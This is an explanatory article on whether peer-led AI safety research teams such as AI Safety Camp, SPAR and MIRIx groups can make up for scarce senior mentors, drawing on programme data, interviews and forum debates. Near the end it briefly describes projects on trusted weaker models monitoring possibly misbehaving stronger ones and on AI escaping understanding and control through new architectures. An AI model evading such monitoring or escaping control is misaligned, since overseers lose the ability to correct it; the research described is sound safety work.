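# Can peer-led research teams make up for the shortage of senior mentors in AI safety?

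## What is the mentor bottleneck, and how could peer-led teams ease it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. It includes experiments on existing language models, mathematics about goal-directed agents, and proposals for how governments should oversee AI companies.

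Many more people want to do AI safety research than its experienced practitioners have time to supervise. The mentor bottleneck is the claim that the field can grow only as fast as those practitioners find time for newcomers. One response is the peer-led team, a small research group run by its members, or by someone at about their level, with no senior mentor in charge. AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time programme that began in 2018 and now runs online, organises newcomers into project teams for about three months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is also remote and part-time, but pairs mentees with mentors, who may be only a few years ahead of them. People usually compare both with MATS, a selective full-time fellowship that places newcomers with established AI safety researchers for 12 weeks.

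### What a senior mentor supplies

A newcomer's first difficulty is choosing a problem. LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four write a paper under an experienced supervisor, warns applicants that learning which projects are promising "often takes many years". It adds that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. LASR gives participants a week to weigh up candidate projects before research begins.

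Part of the trouble is that the field has few ways to check an answer. Ryan Kidd of MATS (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, pointed out that alignment work has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science and engineering. A newcomer can spend months on a dead end without any result revealing it. Kidd also wrote that, once work is under way, a mentor gives fast, well-informed feedback, warns of predictable mistakes, and shares knowledge that nobody has written down. Mentors can also provide resources and contacts. Dan Valentine, a former fellow now at Anthropic, recalls in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* that a mentor got the team access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced them to people who became collaborators.

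Senior mentors also provide references. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations because, in their view, every professor calls their students brilliant.

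When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the fellowship had helped, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The 123 respondents were self-selected and lean towards the successful, so these numbers are only rough evidence. They do suggest that skill matters at least as much as the credential. This distinction is important for peer-led teams because beginners can practise research together but cannot write one another references that an employer will trust.

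Some of a mentor's work does not require a senior researcher. MATS gives each fellow a research manager, who helps to scope the project, keeps it moving and clears obstacles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, notes that a great research manager does not have to be a great researcher. However, research managers are also among the hardest people to find.

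### How short the supply is

MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. It made about 120 offers, roughly one for every eighteen applicants, and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, this was its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At that ratio, doubling the number of fellows would require about 100 more researchers willing to mentor a newcomer for the summer.

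Other programmes are about as hard to enter. Pivotal Research, which runs a similar fellowship, accepts around 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR's most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to its *Advice for applying*.

Low acceptance rates do not by themselves prove a shortage of mentors. The same people apply to several programmes, which inflates each programme's applicant count. Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so the organisers' standards must also be limiting numbers. The programmes together are not small either, as Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish one in 2026.

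The better evidence comes from employers, who told MATS Research in interviews that even where money is available, a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and pass over promising candidates who need some. A few large employers had supervisors to spare but could not use them because of internal headcount limits. These are impressions from interviews, reported by an organisation whose business is matching newcomers with mentors. Zurek's review reaches the same conclusion but is not independent, since by Zurek's own account it relies heavily on material from MATS and Kidd.

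In 2023 Kidd was already arguing that the field lacked "research leads", people able to choose a line of work and direct it. Engineers and assistants were easier to train, because their bootcamps depend on machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, and hardly at all on alignment researchers. Peer-led programmes apply a similar idea to research projects by giving the parts of supervision that don't need a senior mentor to people who are easier to find.

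### Linsefors's argument for an open call

Linda Linsefors, who started the first AI Safety Camp and organised later ones, argued for this approach in 2024. A critic had asked whether the camp made good use of scarce mentors now that MATS existed and was more prestigious.

She would recommend the rival program, MATS, to anyone who can get in, and says it tries to put the best newcomers with the best mentors in the best surroundings. But MATS draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people, which limits how much it can grow. She estimates that after MATS has made its selections, dozens of people who could mentor and would be happy to are still available, as are hundreds of newcomers worth mentoring.

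This seems to put inexperienced people in charge of other inexperienced people, but Linsefors considers an AISC project lead's job much easier than general mentoring. The lead has to propose a project, write a plan for it and run it, but does not have to mentor the team. Linsefors's view is plausible, since a lead needs to know one project well, whereas a mentor has to help with whatever the newcomer brings. The organisers help with the plan where necessary and require leads to work on the project alongside the team. Leads therefore spend more hours than a MATS mentor would, which Linsefors thinks largely makes up for their missing experience.

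Leads accept these terms because they get help with a project they already wanted to do. So an open call can reach people whom the organizers of a prestigious fellowship would never think to approach, and it adds supervision without taking any time from the senior researchers MATS depends on.

This approach can support a respectable number of people and projects. In its 2025 funding case, AI Safety Camp proposed to host up to 40 projects, with more than 150 people, on a staff of three. SPAR, which also sets a lower bar for supervisors than MATS does, advertised at least 130 projects for its spring 2026 round. Comparing these figures with MATS's 120 fellows overstates the scale of both programmes, because their participants work part-time.

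MATS's records give some support to the claim that selective programmes leave good people behind. MATS compared its application data with the ratings that mentors later gave participants, and the data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had no relation to how well they then did. Mentors rate only the people who were good enough to get in, which weakens any correlation of this kind. The figures therefore cannot show that rejected applicants would have done equally well, though they do show that selectors are partly guessing near the cut-off.

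Some people also go through both kinds of programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, counted direct moves in either direction and found 13 fellows who had moved between SPAR and MATS and 9 between AISC and MATS. Sam Holton, who evaluated AISC for the consultancy Arb Research, sees AISC and MATS as complements, with MATS a next step for many AISC participants.

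### What has to be true for this to work

Extra supervision is useful only if the field benefits from having more researchers. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, questioned whether it does. They believe that each additional researcher now brings smaller returns, especially outside the most talented tenth, and that the field needs generalists, who manage projects, run organisations or make grants, more than it needs researchers. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies draw hundreds of applications but at most five suitable candidates. Their claims call for some caution because they were recruiting for a generalist residency at the time.

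The opposite view is still common. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide, calls for more people "across the board" and adds that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. If a few people produce most of the value, a wide search is more likely to find them, but most of the others it brings in will add rather little. One argument for peer-led teams is that their leads spend three months recruiting, planning and managing, which is close to the experience that Kairos and Constellation find missing.

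A lead must also pick a problem that deserves several people's time, a skill that LASR Labs thinks takes years to develop. Linsefors filtered projects lightly, accepting any with a reasonable plan, a tolerable risk of doing harm and a coherent account of how it might reduce the danger from AI. She talked through that account with every lead in her part of the programme. She defended this approach by arguing that the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people find such things by following their own ideas without curation from above. She added that participants are adults who can read the plan before joining. This is a decent reason for the field to try many things at once, but a much weaker reason for a newcomer to trust a particular project. The organisers have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In a later appeal for funds, AI Safety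 Camp said it intended to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously when leads apply.

Finally, people who finish a peer-led team need positions to move into. In their 2025 funding case, AI Safety Camp's organisers conceded that many programmes now train newcomers and that the community's bottlenecks "have shifted to salary funding and org management". They still argued for keeping the camp alive, because institutions are becoming more aware of AI's risks and may create many more positions, and because rebuilding the camp from nothing would cost more than maintaining it. This is a sensible enough argument for funding the camp as insurance, but it is much more modest than the claim that hundreds of people are waiting for a supervisor.

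Senior people are still scarce, though, and the organisers' remark and the MATS Research interviews together suggest that the shortage now takes effect later, at hiring. An employer without enough managers cannot take on someone who needs supervision, however that person learned to do research. Peer-led teams let more people start, but those people then compete for the attention of the same few seniors with MATS fellows, who have a known mentor to vouch for them. Funding salaries may be the easier part of the problem. Kairos and Constellation report that many in the field expect funding to grow significantly within two to three years, and they name people as the constraint.

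AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as programming on their own, are making things harder for juniors. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers get far more out of these tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors tend to accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite everything. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more "research taste", the ability to find promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance. Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work.

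The interviews are a year old, a long time in the development of coding agents, and neither organisation describes agents doing the mentoring. If the forecast is right, a peer-led team's experiments will become easier to run, but judgement about which ones to run, which beginners often lack, will matter more. More encouragingly for Linsefors, most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who open up entirely new lines of research to become more valuable, and a programme that tries unfashionable ideas might find a few of them.

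### From no senior mentor to one for nearly every fellow

Existing formats differ mainly in how much senior time each newcomer receives. MIRIx groups received the least. They were independent local groups that worked without a senior researcher in charge, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covered their basic expenses. MIRI's 2019 "Alignment Research Field Guide" describes this way of working. AI Safety Camp gives each team a project lead, who is expected to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme, but no standing in the field. SPAR looks for mentors with at least the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, and some of its mentors are well-established researchers. MATS offers the most senior time. It places its fellows full-time and in person with established researchers or their groups, and adds a research manager,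 a stipend and a computing budget.

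## How can a small group do research without a senior researcher?

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* advises MIRIx groups on how to do original work. MIRI researcher Abram Demski posted it online in March 2019, signed by the whole research team. MIRI said it based the guide on its own experience of what makes research groups succeed or fail.

MIRI argued for local groups by comparing AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, to a solid iron cube one metre on each side. By MIRI's figures, the cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and a person can lift about 100, so roughly 150 people should be able to move it, but only about ten fit around it. MIRI thought alignment was short of "surface area" in the same way, and that local groups would let more people work on it. MIRI, which was in the position of a mentor, also did not want to become "the bottleneck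 or authority" on how people may think about the problem.

A new group can work for months on something that has little to do with alignment. The cube analogy leaves out this difficulty, because everyone who gets a hand on the cube knows which way is up.

### From a list of questions to a written result

In MIRI's procedure, the group starts by listing questions on a whiteboard, mostly about things the members don't know how to do or find confusing. Anyone who can't think of a question is supposed to announce that they must know how to solve the whole problem, and then explain the solution until they get stuck.

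The group picks whichever question seems most interesting. Whoever proposed it explains what they want to know and what they think might be possible. Members then write down everything that seems relevant without worrying whether it is true, and go back to make each claim precise enough to be definitely true or false. They work through the simplest case that still confuses them. They can follow side-tracks as long as they stay curious. If this produces a mathematical result, or even a precise mathematical question, someone should write it up properly, partly because writing improves the writer's understanding.

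MIRI says much of its progress happens this way. In 2019 a good part of its published work was mathematics about idealised agents, which needs little more than a whiteboard. A group that wanted to run experiments on large language models would also need computing power, engineering and more advance planning. For comparison, AI Safety Camp asks a project lead for a written plan before there is a team.

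### Group rules and conversation roles

MIRI advises a founder to start with one or two partners and try doing research together a few times, because a direction is much harder to agree on in a larger group. The founder then holds a first larger meeting with three to six new people, where the group begins by electing a president. The president may not do much, but has the authority to set an agenda and keep people to it. Members then propose topics, split into small groups, talk for 45 minutes, come back to compare notes, take a break and start again. MIRI also stresses food, and tells organisers to estimate what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking and mood would be worth and spend that much on snacks.

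A group might welcome anyone at a meeting but be more selective about full membership. MIRI wants known decision-makers who can turn people away without giving reasons, and suggests interviews or several recommendations. Newcomers get small tasks first, such as giving a ten-minute talk at their third meeting, and bigger ones later, such as setting the agenda. Reading and discussing existing material should take up fewer than half of the meetings, ideally fewer than a third.

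MIRI recommends that two people do most of the talking at any one time in a conversation. The transmitter tries to get an idea across. The receiver tries to understand it by rephrasing it, drawing it, or asking questions that would tell two possible meanings apart. Everyone else, the audience, watches for places where the two are talking past each other and speaks perhaps a tenth of the words. Roles can change when someone in the audience interrupts.

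The receiver, who listens while the transmitter works out an idea, holds back criticism at first, even after spotting a fatal flaw. A half-formed idea is usually wrong as stated, and MIRI worries that criticizing it early will stop the transmitter from uncovering the intuition behind it. Once the transmitter has a firm proposal, the receiver should try to show that it fails.

These rules cover a fair amount of what a mentor does. The president keeps the work moving, and the receiver gives quick feedback but lacks a senior researcher's knowledge of which mistakes are common. MIRI described its advice on group dynamics as "half-baked" and told readers to treat it as true in spirit but false in detail.

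### One afternoon with six people

Suppose six people meet on a Saturday: Ana, whom the others have elected president, and Ben, Carla, Dev, Ella and Farid. They spend fifteen minutes listing questions, and Ben's attracts the most interest. He describes an AI system that proposes plans, which people score imperfectly, and then carries out the highest-scoring plan. He asks whether the outcome gets better or worse if the system searches through more plans. Six is too many for one conversation, so Ana splits them into two groups, both working on Ben's question.

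| | Transmitter | Receiver | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first group | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Round 1, second group | Dev | Ella | Farid |
| Round 2, first group | Ella | Ana | Ben |
| Round 2, second group | Farid | Dev | Carla |

Ben warns Carla that he is probably wrong, then claims that more searching always makes things worse, because the winner will be whichever plan best fools the scorers. Carla can already think of counterexamples, but instead of raising them she asks whether he means that the winning score exaggerates how good the plan is, or that the plan really is worse than one found with less searching. Ana points out that he has been switching between the two, and Ben settles on the second.

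In the other group, Dev thinks more searching always helps. Ella asks for the simplest case and writes

score = value + error,

where value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. A plan's true value is then, on average, half its score, so a higher score does mean a better plan. The top scorer out of ten plans is on average about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the top scorer out of a hundred about 1.8. Farid wonders aloud whether real scorers' mistakes look anything like a bell curve.

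When the groups compare notes, their answers conflict. Ana writes a new question on the board about which kinds of error make extra searching harmful, and they take a ten-minute break.

In the second round Ella explains her formula to Ana, who attacks it because it is now a definite claim. Ana asks what happens if one plan in a thousand tricks the scorers into giving it top marks, whatever its merits. A system that searches ten plans has only a 1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that searches 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and it then carries out a plan that is on average no better than one picked at random. Searching more plans therefore helps for a while, but eventually the whole gain is lost. Ben says this is the problem he had been trying to describe. He might well have dropped the idea if Carla had refuted his first version of it.

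Farid proposes limiting the number of plans they search. Dev works out that if one plan in a thousand is a trick, the chance of meeting one stays below 5% with up to 51 plans. Carla asks how anybody would find out that the rate is one in a thousand. Nobody knows, so Dev adds it to the questions he will email round. Ella agrees to write up the result, and they set the next date before they leave.

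### Should beginners read first?

The six have learned something, but little of it is new. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists a "Goodhart Taxonomy", which sorts the ways optimising an imperfect measure goes wrong, and they would have found most of their answer by reading it for an hour. The main dispute about MIRI's advice is whether they should have read it first.

MIRI advised newcomers against studying first and contributing later. There is always more to read, and people find it hard to judge in advance how much they need, so they may hesitate for years or defer to authority. Someone who investigates what confuses them quickly finds out whether they understand it. MIRI also wanted variety, since a hundred bright people who have absorbed the same papers will tend to ask the same questions. It told beginners to try their first five ideas even if they were sure the ideas were wrong, and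 to see where they failed.

In January 2019, an AI safety meetup in Paris held a session on training AI systems from human preferences. The participants were well qualified and had often heard of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but none could explain its basic set-up. The organiser dropped the lesson and asked what they would do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth. A teenager who had competed in informatics olympiads took the pen and started calculating probabilities. The organiser remembered it as the best discussion of the year, though the participants still didn't know how reinforcement learning works.

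In December 2019, users of the forum LessWrong debated when it is good advice to ignore existing research. One user said almost never, including in alignment. The user agreed with MIRI that nobody needs to master linear algebra, probability and machine learning before thinking about an important question, but argued that beginners will have questions almost immediately and should then look for what others have written about them. The user accepted that working things out from first principles builds intuition, because people try the failed approaches that papers leave out, but thought it was far too slow to be worthwhile in most cases.

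Others wanted people to think about the problem alone first, then read everything about it, and then combine the two. One had spent a month of the first year at university looking for a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a famously hard logic problem. The attempt failed, as the student more or less expected, but it made the standard theory much easier to follow because much of it was already familiar. Working in this order seems the best answer to the worry about repeating known work. Rediscovery is a decent exercise as long as the group soon finds out that the result was already known, and MIRI's own rule leaves up to half of the meetings for reading.

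How long to think about a problem before reading about it depends on how much there is to read. Several people in the 2019 discussion defended putting off the reading in alignment, saying the field was young and had little worth building on. That argument is weaker now that so many fellows pass through the field's research programmes and many of them write papers.

Reading does less to answer the other objection, that novices can't tell a good question from a bad one. Curiosity can guide people to questions they will work hard on, but it is little help in judging whether the work matters. In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2019, an alignment researcher mildly objected to the guide on this point, saying that there are ways to check how promising an idea is and that people should use them. The same reviewer thought the advice was right for its likely readers, whose self-criticism stops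 them before they begin. That is fair for a group's first few meetings, but a group that intends to spend six months on a question has more to lose. It would do well to show its list of questions to an experienced researcher and see which ones interest that person, which would take perhaps an hour of the researcher's time.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, strongly recommended the guide in March 2019 to anyone wanting to get into research, but added that it was not the advice to give someone trying to publish papers or break into academia. This is a serious reservation for newcomers without a mentor, who have nobody to vouch for them and so depend more than most on work that strangers can judge. Another reviewer of the 2019 posts called the guide "better than anything I've read in its reference class". This praise shows that people found the advice sensible, but it is little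 evidence of how groups fared when they followed it.

### What became of the MIRIx groups

The first MIRIx group formed before the MIRIx programme existed. Scott Garrabrant writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he met Demski at a local meetup in Los Angeles and found that Demski was almost the only other person working on the same problem, which was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute. They started a group to work on it in April 2014. The next month MIRI (2014) launched MIRIx and offered to fund such workshops, which could be as modest as some friends reading papers over snacks.

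The group soon gave up its first proposal. In August Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and discussed the subject with its researchers, and soon after, Garrabrant set the group a new goal, the Benford test. The test uses statements such as "the first digit of this number is 1", where the number is too large for any feasible calculation to reveal the digit. Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, suggests that such a statement is true with probability log₁₀ 2, or about 30%. An algorithm passes if its probabilities converge to the right figure for sequences of statements like this, whose truth looks random to any fast algorithm. The group failed for about six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it ugly. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published the work as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford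 Test* (2016) at a conference on artificial general intelligence.

Garrabrant joined MIRI full-time in December 2015. Two months later he saw that a single condition would make an algorithm pass the test and give it another desirable property. The condition is that no gambler betting against the algorithm's probabilities can turn a finite stake into unlimited winnings. The same day, a colleague at MIRI helped him show that the condition could be met. This work led to logical induction, which MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) described as possibly its most significant technical result to date. MIRI hired Demski in 2017.

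Two peers working at a whiteboard started a line of research that mattered a great deal to MIRI. But both had been working on the problem before they met, and the decisive step came after Garrabrant had moved into an office full of specialists, so they were not typical beginners. This also happened before MIRI wrote the guide, so it doesn't test the guide's advice.

There is much less evidence about the other groups. MIRI listed 15, from Kagoshima to Zagreb, and hoped they would introduce more people to the subject and help it find researchers to invite or hire. It later named them among the places where it got to know future recruits for its mathematical work. Some events included senior researchers. For example, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took part in a MIRIx workshop hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.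 MIRI counted "dozens" of MIRIx events in 2016 but did not report their results, and it left the groups out of its review of 2017. When MIRI (2019) announced the guide, it named three groups that were becoming more active, one of which was just starting and another restarting. Nobody appears to have published a count of the groups' papers or of the members who went on to research jobs.

MIRI discontinued MIRIx in 2024 without giving a reason on the programme's page. That year MIRI was moving from technical research towards communications and policy, as a member of its staff explained in *What is MIRI currently doing?*, so a programme for finding mathematicians would have been less useful to it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page still lists the guide as a resource.

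## How do AI Safety Camp and SPAR divide up a mentor's work?

AI Safety Camp started a year before MIRI published its guide. MIRI wanted local groups to manage without experts, but the camp's founders hoped to keep some expert help while using as little of the experts' time as possible. Neither Linsefors nor Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded the camp and has coordinated it for most of its history, was a senior researcher in the field. When the organisers published their plan, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI and its safety online for about a year, and Ellen managed operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands.

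The organisers have since changed their minds more than once about who should choose the problem a team works on.

### Participants' proposals, then mentors' problems

In the 2018 plan, participants proposed the projects. Experts from AI safety organisations would comment on the proposals in one or two sessions of several hours, then spend about as long commenting on draft papers at the end, much like peer reviewers. In between, teams of three to five people would work on their own for five to ten hours a week and then finish the work together at an in-person camp. The organisers thought advice was most useful at the beginning and the end. They had also asked around, and expected experts to agree to that much but to be harder to recruit for anything ongoing.

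The organisers said a poor choice of question was one of the main ways a project could fail. To reduce the risk, they favoured questions that several people could work on in parallel, that allowed quick progress and that stayed close to published work, such as those listed under "future work" in recent papers. Using a listed question lets a team benefit from a senior researcher's judgement with little effort, because someone who knows the field has already written the question down. The organisers accepted that this approach would favour incremental research, and hoped participants would go on to riskier problems later.

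AI Safety Camp held its first camp on Gran Canaria in April 2018. For the second, in Prague that October, small groups prepared online for seven weeks and then spent ten days together.

According to Ellen's reply to Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), the camp's first participants already knew the field fairly well, but later editions admitted people who had spent less time considering which problems to work on. The organisers mostly gave these teams a list of willing mentors to contact once they had chosen a topic, and at best a few teams per camp found a suitable mentor. This was awkward because the less prepared teams had to choose a problem before they could ask anyone for help.

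In 2022 the organisers reversed this arrangement, with mentors setting open research problems and participants applying to work on them. Steiner suspected that they made the change because some teams had picked poor projects and run into trouble.

### How much the mentors mattered

Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from the editions before the change. Participants cared surprisingly little about mentorship. Most mentors did not put in many hours, which Steiner thought understandable, so the teams made the decisions themselves. The typical mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report.

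The people Steiner met had usually thought about alignment for a year or more and had good technical skills, but little research experience. Each team's project took about a hundred hours. Participants told Steiner that they could have been more ambitious and had mainly wanted to produce something they were proud of. Many learned more about themselves than about AI. After the interviews, Steiner attributed about 35% of the camp's value to helping people find out whether research suited them, 30% to giving them something to show employers, and 15% to the research itself, down from 25% before the interviews.

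If most of the benefit comes from trying research out, mentors may well contribute only a small part of it. But the interviews are weak evidence about mentors who spend a lot of time with their teams, since few participants had one. One of the most valuable things a senior mentor can do is talk a team out of a problem that isn't worth solving. Participants are badly placed to notice when this guidance is missing, because they can spend a hundred hours on such a problem, enjoy the work and learn a lot from it.

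Ellen's reply gives some evidence from the 2022 edition, in which mentors did choose the problems. Half or more of the teams explored angles their mentors had not planned. By Ellen's count, about three mentors were somewhat to very positive about this experience and another three were a little negative. Some of the teams that departed from the plan may have found a better angle, and others may have failed to do what the mentor wanted. Either way, having an experienced person set the problem did not keep these teams on it for long.

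Steiner also wondered whether closer supervision raises total output, since the mentor and the team could otherwise have worked on separate topics. Ellen thought it definitely did not within a single five-month edition, but was very unsure about the longer run. On balance, Ellen guessed that the mentors' involvement was somewhat more likely to help than not, compared with the quick comments on a proposal and a later draft that the founders had planned in 2018, but that it made a really new approach less likely.

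### A written plan and a project lead

The organisers planned an in-person edition for autumn 2022 in which about six past participants and reviewers would each invite independent researchers to explore a neglected area. They then opened this kind of role to applicants, and since about 2023 anyone with a suitable idea and some research experience has been able to apply to lead a team.

AI Safety Camp looked for thoughtful leads who might one day become well-recognised researchers. Leads also took over the organisers' most time-consuming job, sorting applications from would-be team members. Reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a specialised project, while leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with for three months. One virtual edition under this system had fourteen teams.

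The organisers called these people research leads up to the 2025 edition and now call them project leads. The newer name better suits the range of projects AI Safety Camp advertised for the 2026 edition, which included a YouTube channel about the risk of losing control of AI, a campaign to unite artists, teachers and religious leaders, and experiments on language models. According to AI Safety Camp's funding case for that edition, Ellen coordinates the projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development, and Robert Kralisch, a later organiser, coordinates the conceptual and technical research. Linsefors was to take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser.

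Prospective leads for AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition had to submit a written proposal by 28 September 2025. The camp guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time. The organiser whose ideas best matched the project then commented on the proposal, with help from former leads and up to a handful of other trusted people. Applicants had until 19 October to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

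Their criteria were close to the ones Linsefors had used. The first was the project's theory of change, or how its success would make the world safer. They also asked whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months and whether the lead had the skills, commitment and time to see it through. They would turn down any project they thought would advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. The idea did not have to be original, as long as the lead understood it and cited its source.

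Accepted proposals went online on 25 October, and leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. The teams worked from 12 January to 19 April 2026 and met weekly, and presentations were planned for the following weekend. Every lead had to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp. In 2024, AI Safety Camp gave each team a coordinator, presumably so the research lead did not have to organise everything.

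Under this schedule, no one outside the project reviews the work between October, when the plan is accepted, and the presentations in April. How much that matters depends on the project. Ihor Kendiukhov's project, for example, aimed to extend published experiments in which a trusted but weaker AI model monitors a more capable one that might misbehave. The team wanted to know whether other arrangements of models would work better as the gap in ability widened. Experienced researchers had already designed the basic test, and the team could learn a good deal from its results about whether an idea worked.

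Matt Farr's project was conceptual. Farr argued that future AI systems might escape attempts to understand and control them by moving to unfamiliar architectures, and wanted a team to make that argument more rigorous. The team could not use a test of that kind to find out whether it had gone wrong. But Farr had already presented the idea at several events and heard some reactions from other researchers. A lead with a new and untested argument would need a knowledgeable critic much more, and has to find one.

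### Has the scarcity only moved?

Linsefors has called feedback on proposals the system's biggest bottleneck. Some of the shortage of experienced people's time has therefore moved from the months of research to the weeks before them, though a rough calculation suggests that the shortage has also shrunk. If reading a proposal, commenting on it and holding a call takes an experienced person three hours, forty proposals take 120 hours. Meeting forty teams for an hour each per week would take a senior mentor 560 hours over the fourteen weeks of the 2026 edition.

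Even the smaller number, 120 hours, is a full-time job for one person over the three weeks between the two deadlines. The organisers also have to read the proposals they reject. AI Safety Camp warned applicants that how much help they got would depend on how many people applied.

Judgement is scarce as well as time. AI Safety Camp can spread the reading among organisers and former leads, but this doesn't guarantee that any of them can judge whether a particular problem matters. The organisers have promised stricter checks of research assumptions, which would make the feedback better but slower. In its funding appeal for the 12th edition, the camp planned to look for another organiser if it reached the higher of two targets.

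The 12th edition appears to be going ahead. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory updated on 4 November, listed the application period for team members as 13 to 29 November. If the organisers follow the previous year's calendar, leads choose their teams in December and start work in January 2027.

### SPAR's near-peer mentors

Steiner guessed in 2022 that more than 2,000 people would want to try alignment research in something like the camp, and thought this was enough for one exact copy of the camp or about four programmes with slightly different audiences. SPAR is in effect one of those variations. It began as a programme in which groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford matched students around the world with advisers for guided projects. Kairos has run it since the spring 2025 round, as agucova announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (2024).

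SPAR has grown quickly under Kairos. For autumn 2025, it offered more than 80 projects, nearly twice as many as in the previous round, and expected to accept over 200 mentees. For spring 2026, it listed 137 projects. SPAR described that round as the largest yet held by any AI safety research fellowship, and it was SPAR's first to include biosecurity.

A SPAR mentor proposes a project, decides what to ask applicants, and chooses the mentees, but may accept none. SPAR advertises the project and handles the administration. It also requires mentees to write regular reports so that the work doesn't stall between meetings.

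A SPAR mentor therefore has more authority than an AISC lead and usually more experience, so SPAR is not strictly peer-led. But many of its mentors are near-peers, since a MATS scholar can meet SPAR's minimum requirements for mentors without having supervised anybody. The spring 2026 list includes the computer scientists Dawn Song of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, as well as mentors who give MATS as their affiliation or describe themselves as independent.

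SPAR handles this range of experience with a sensible rule that gives more experienced people a wider choice of problems. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within the programme's focus areas, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to their existing research. An established researcher has usually guided a MATS scholar's research, so the new project benefits from some of that person's judgement without taking up more of their time. AISC has no equivalent rule, so its leads are freer to try something unusual but also more likely to choose badly.

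Some SPAR projects also run for more than one round. In the spring 2026 round, for example, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri continued work they had begun with earlier mentees on measuring how well AI agents understand their own situation. New mentees on such projects start with a problem that others have already spent months on.

### Who does what, and for how many hours

The two programmes divide the work roughly as follows.

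| Part of a mentor's work | AI Safety Camp | SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Project lead | Mentor |
| Checking that it matters | Organisers, using the written plan | Mentor, and SPAR, which asks for a theory of change |
| Choosing the team | Project lead | Mentor |
| Keeping the work moving | Project lead | Mentor, and SPAR through written reports |
| Expert feedback along the way | Nobody, unless the lead is an expert or finds one | Mentor |
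| Money for computing and tools | Up to $1,000 a project, in the 12th edition's budget | Grants of up to $30,000 a project |
| Vouching for a newcomer | Nobody with an established reputation, as a rule | Mentor, whose reputation varies |

An AISC lead probably spends more time with each person than a SPAR mentor does. The lead's minimum of ten hours a week comes to two hours per member in a team of five. SPAR mentors commit to two to ten hours a week, which would give each of five mentees 0.4 to 2 hours.

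Most teams are smaller than that. AISC's plan for 40 projects and more than 150 people implies three or four members for each lead, or about 2.5 to 3.3 hours per member. SPAR's figures for autumn 2025 imply about two and a half mentees per project, or between 0.8 and 4 hours each. The ranges overlap, and a SPAR mentee with a mentor who gives more hours may get more time than anyone at AISC.

These numbers overstate how much supervision AISC offers compared with SPAR, because an AISC lead's ten hours include doing their own research and running the project, while SPAR's hours are for supervision. But a newcomer can learn a lot by working on the same problem as someone slightly more experienced, even when that person isn't formally supervising.

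The supervisor's knowledge also matters. A well-informed mentor might need only half an hour to notice that a team is repeating a known mistake, while a lead who has never come across it could miss it all spring. SPAR mentors give at least two hours a week for three months, or about 26 hours on a single project, whereas the camp's original advisers would have given a few hours at the start and a few at the end. Steiner's participants, whose mentors were mostly absent, are therefore a poor guide to how much a SPAR mentee gains.

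Vouching for participants is the hardest part of a mentor's work to hand to someone less senior. In AI Safety Camp's early days, its organisers discussed evaluating participants so they could recommend the best to senior researchers. Ellen recalled that they decided against it because people might feel watched and compete to show off their own work. They also doubted that they could fairly assess performance on such varied open problems. The decision was probably good for the teams, but it left participants without a recommendation from the camp itself.

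A SPAR mentor can provide a reference, though one from someone who was a MATS scholar last year will carry less weight with an employer than one from Hadfield-Menell. SPAR partly makes up for this by ending each round with a Demo Day, which AI safety organisations attend, so potential employers can look at the work for themselves.

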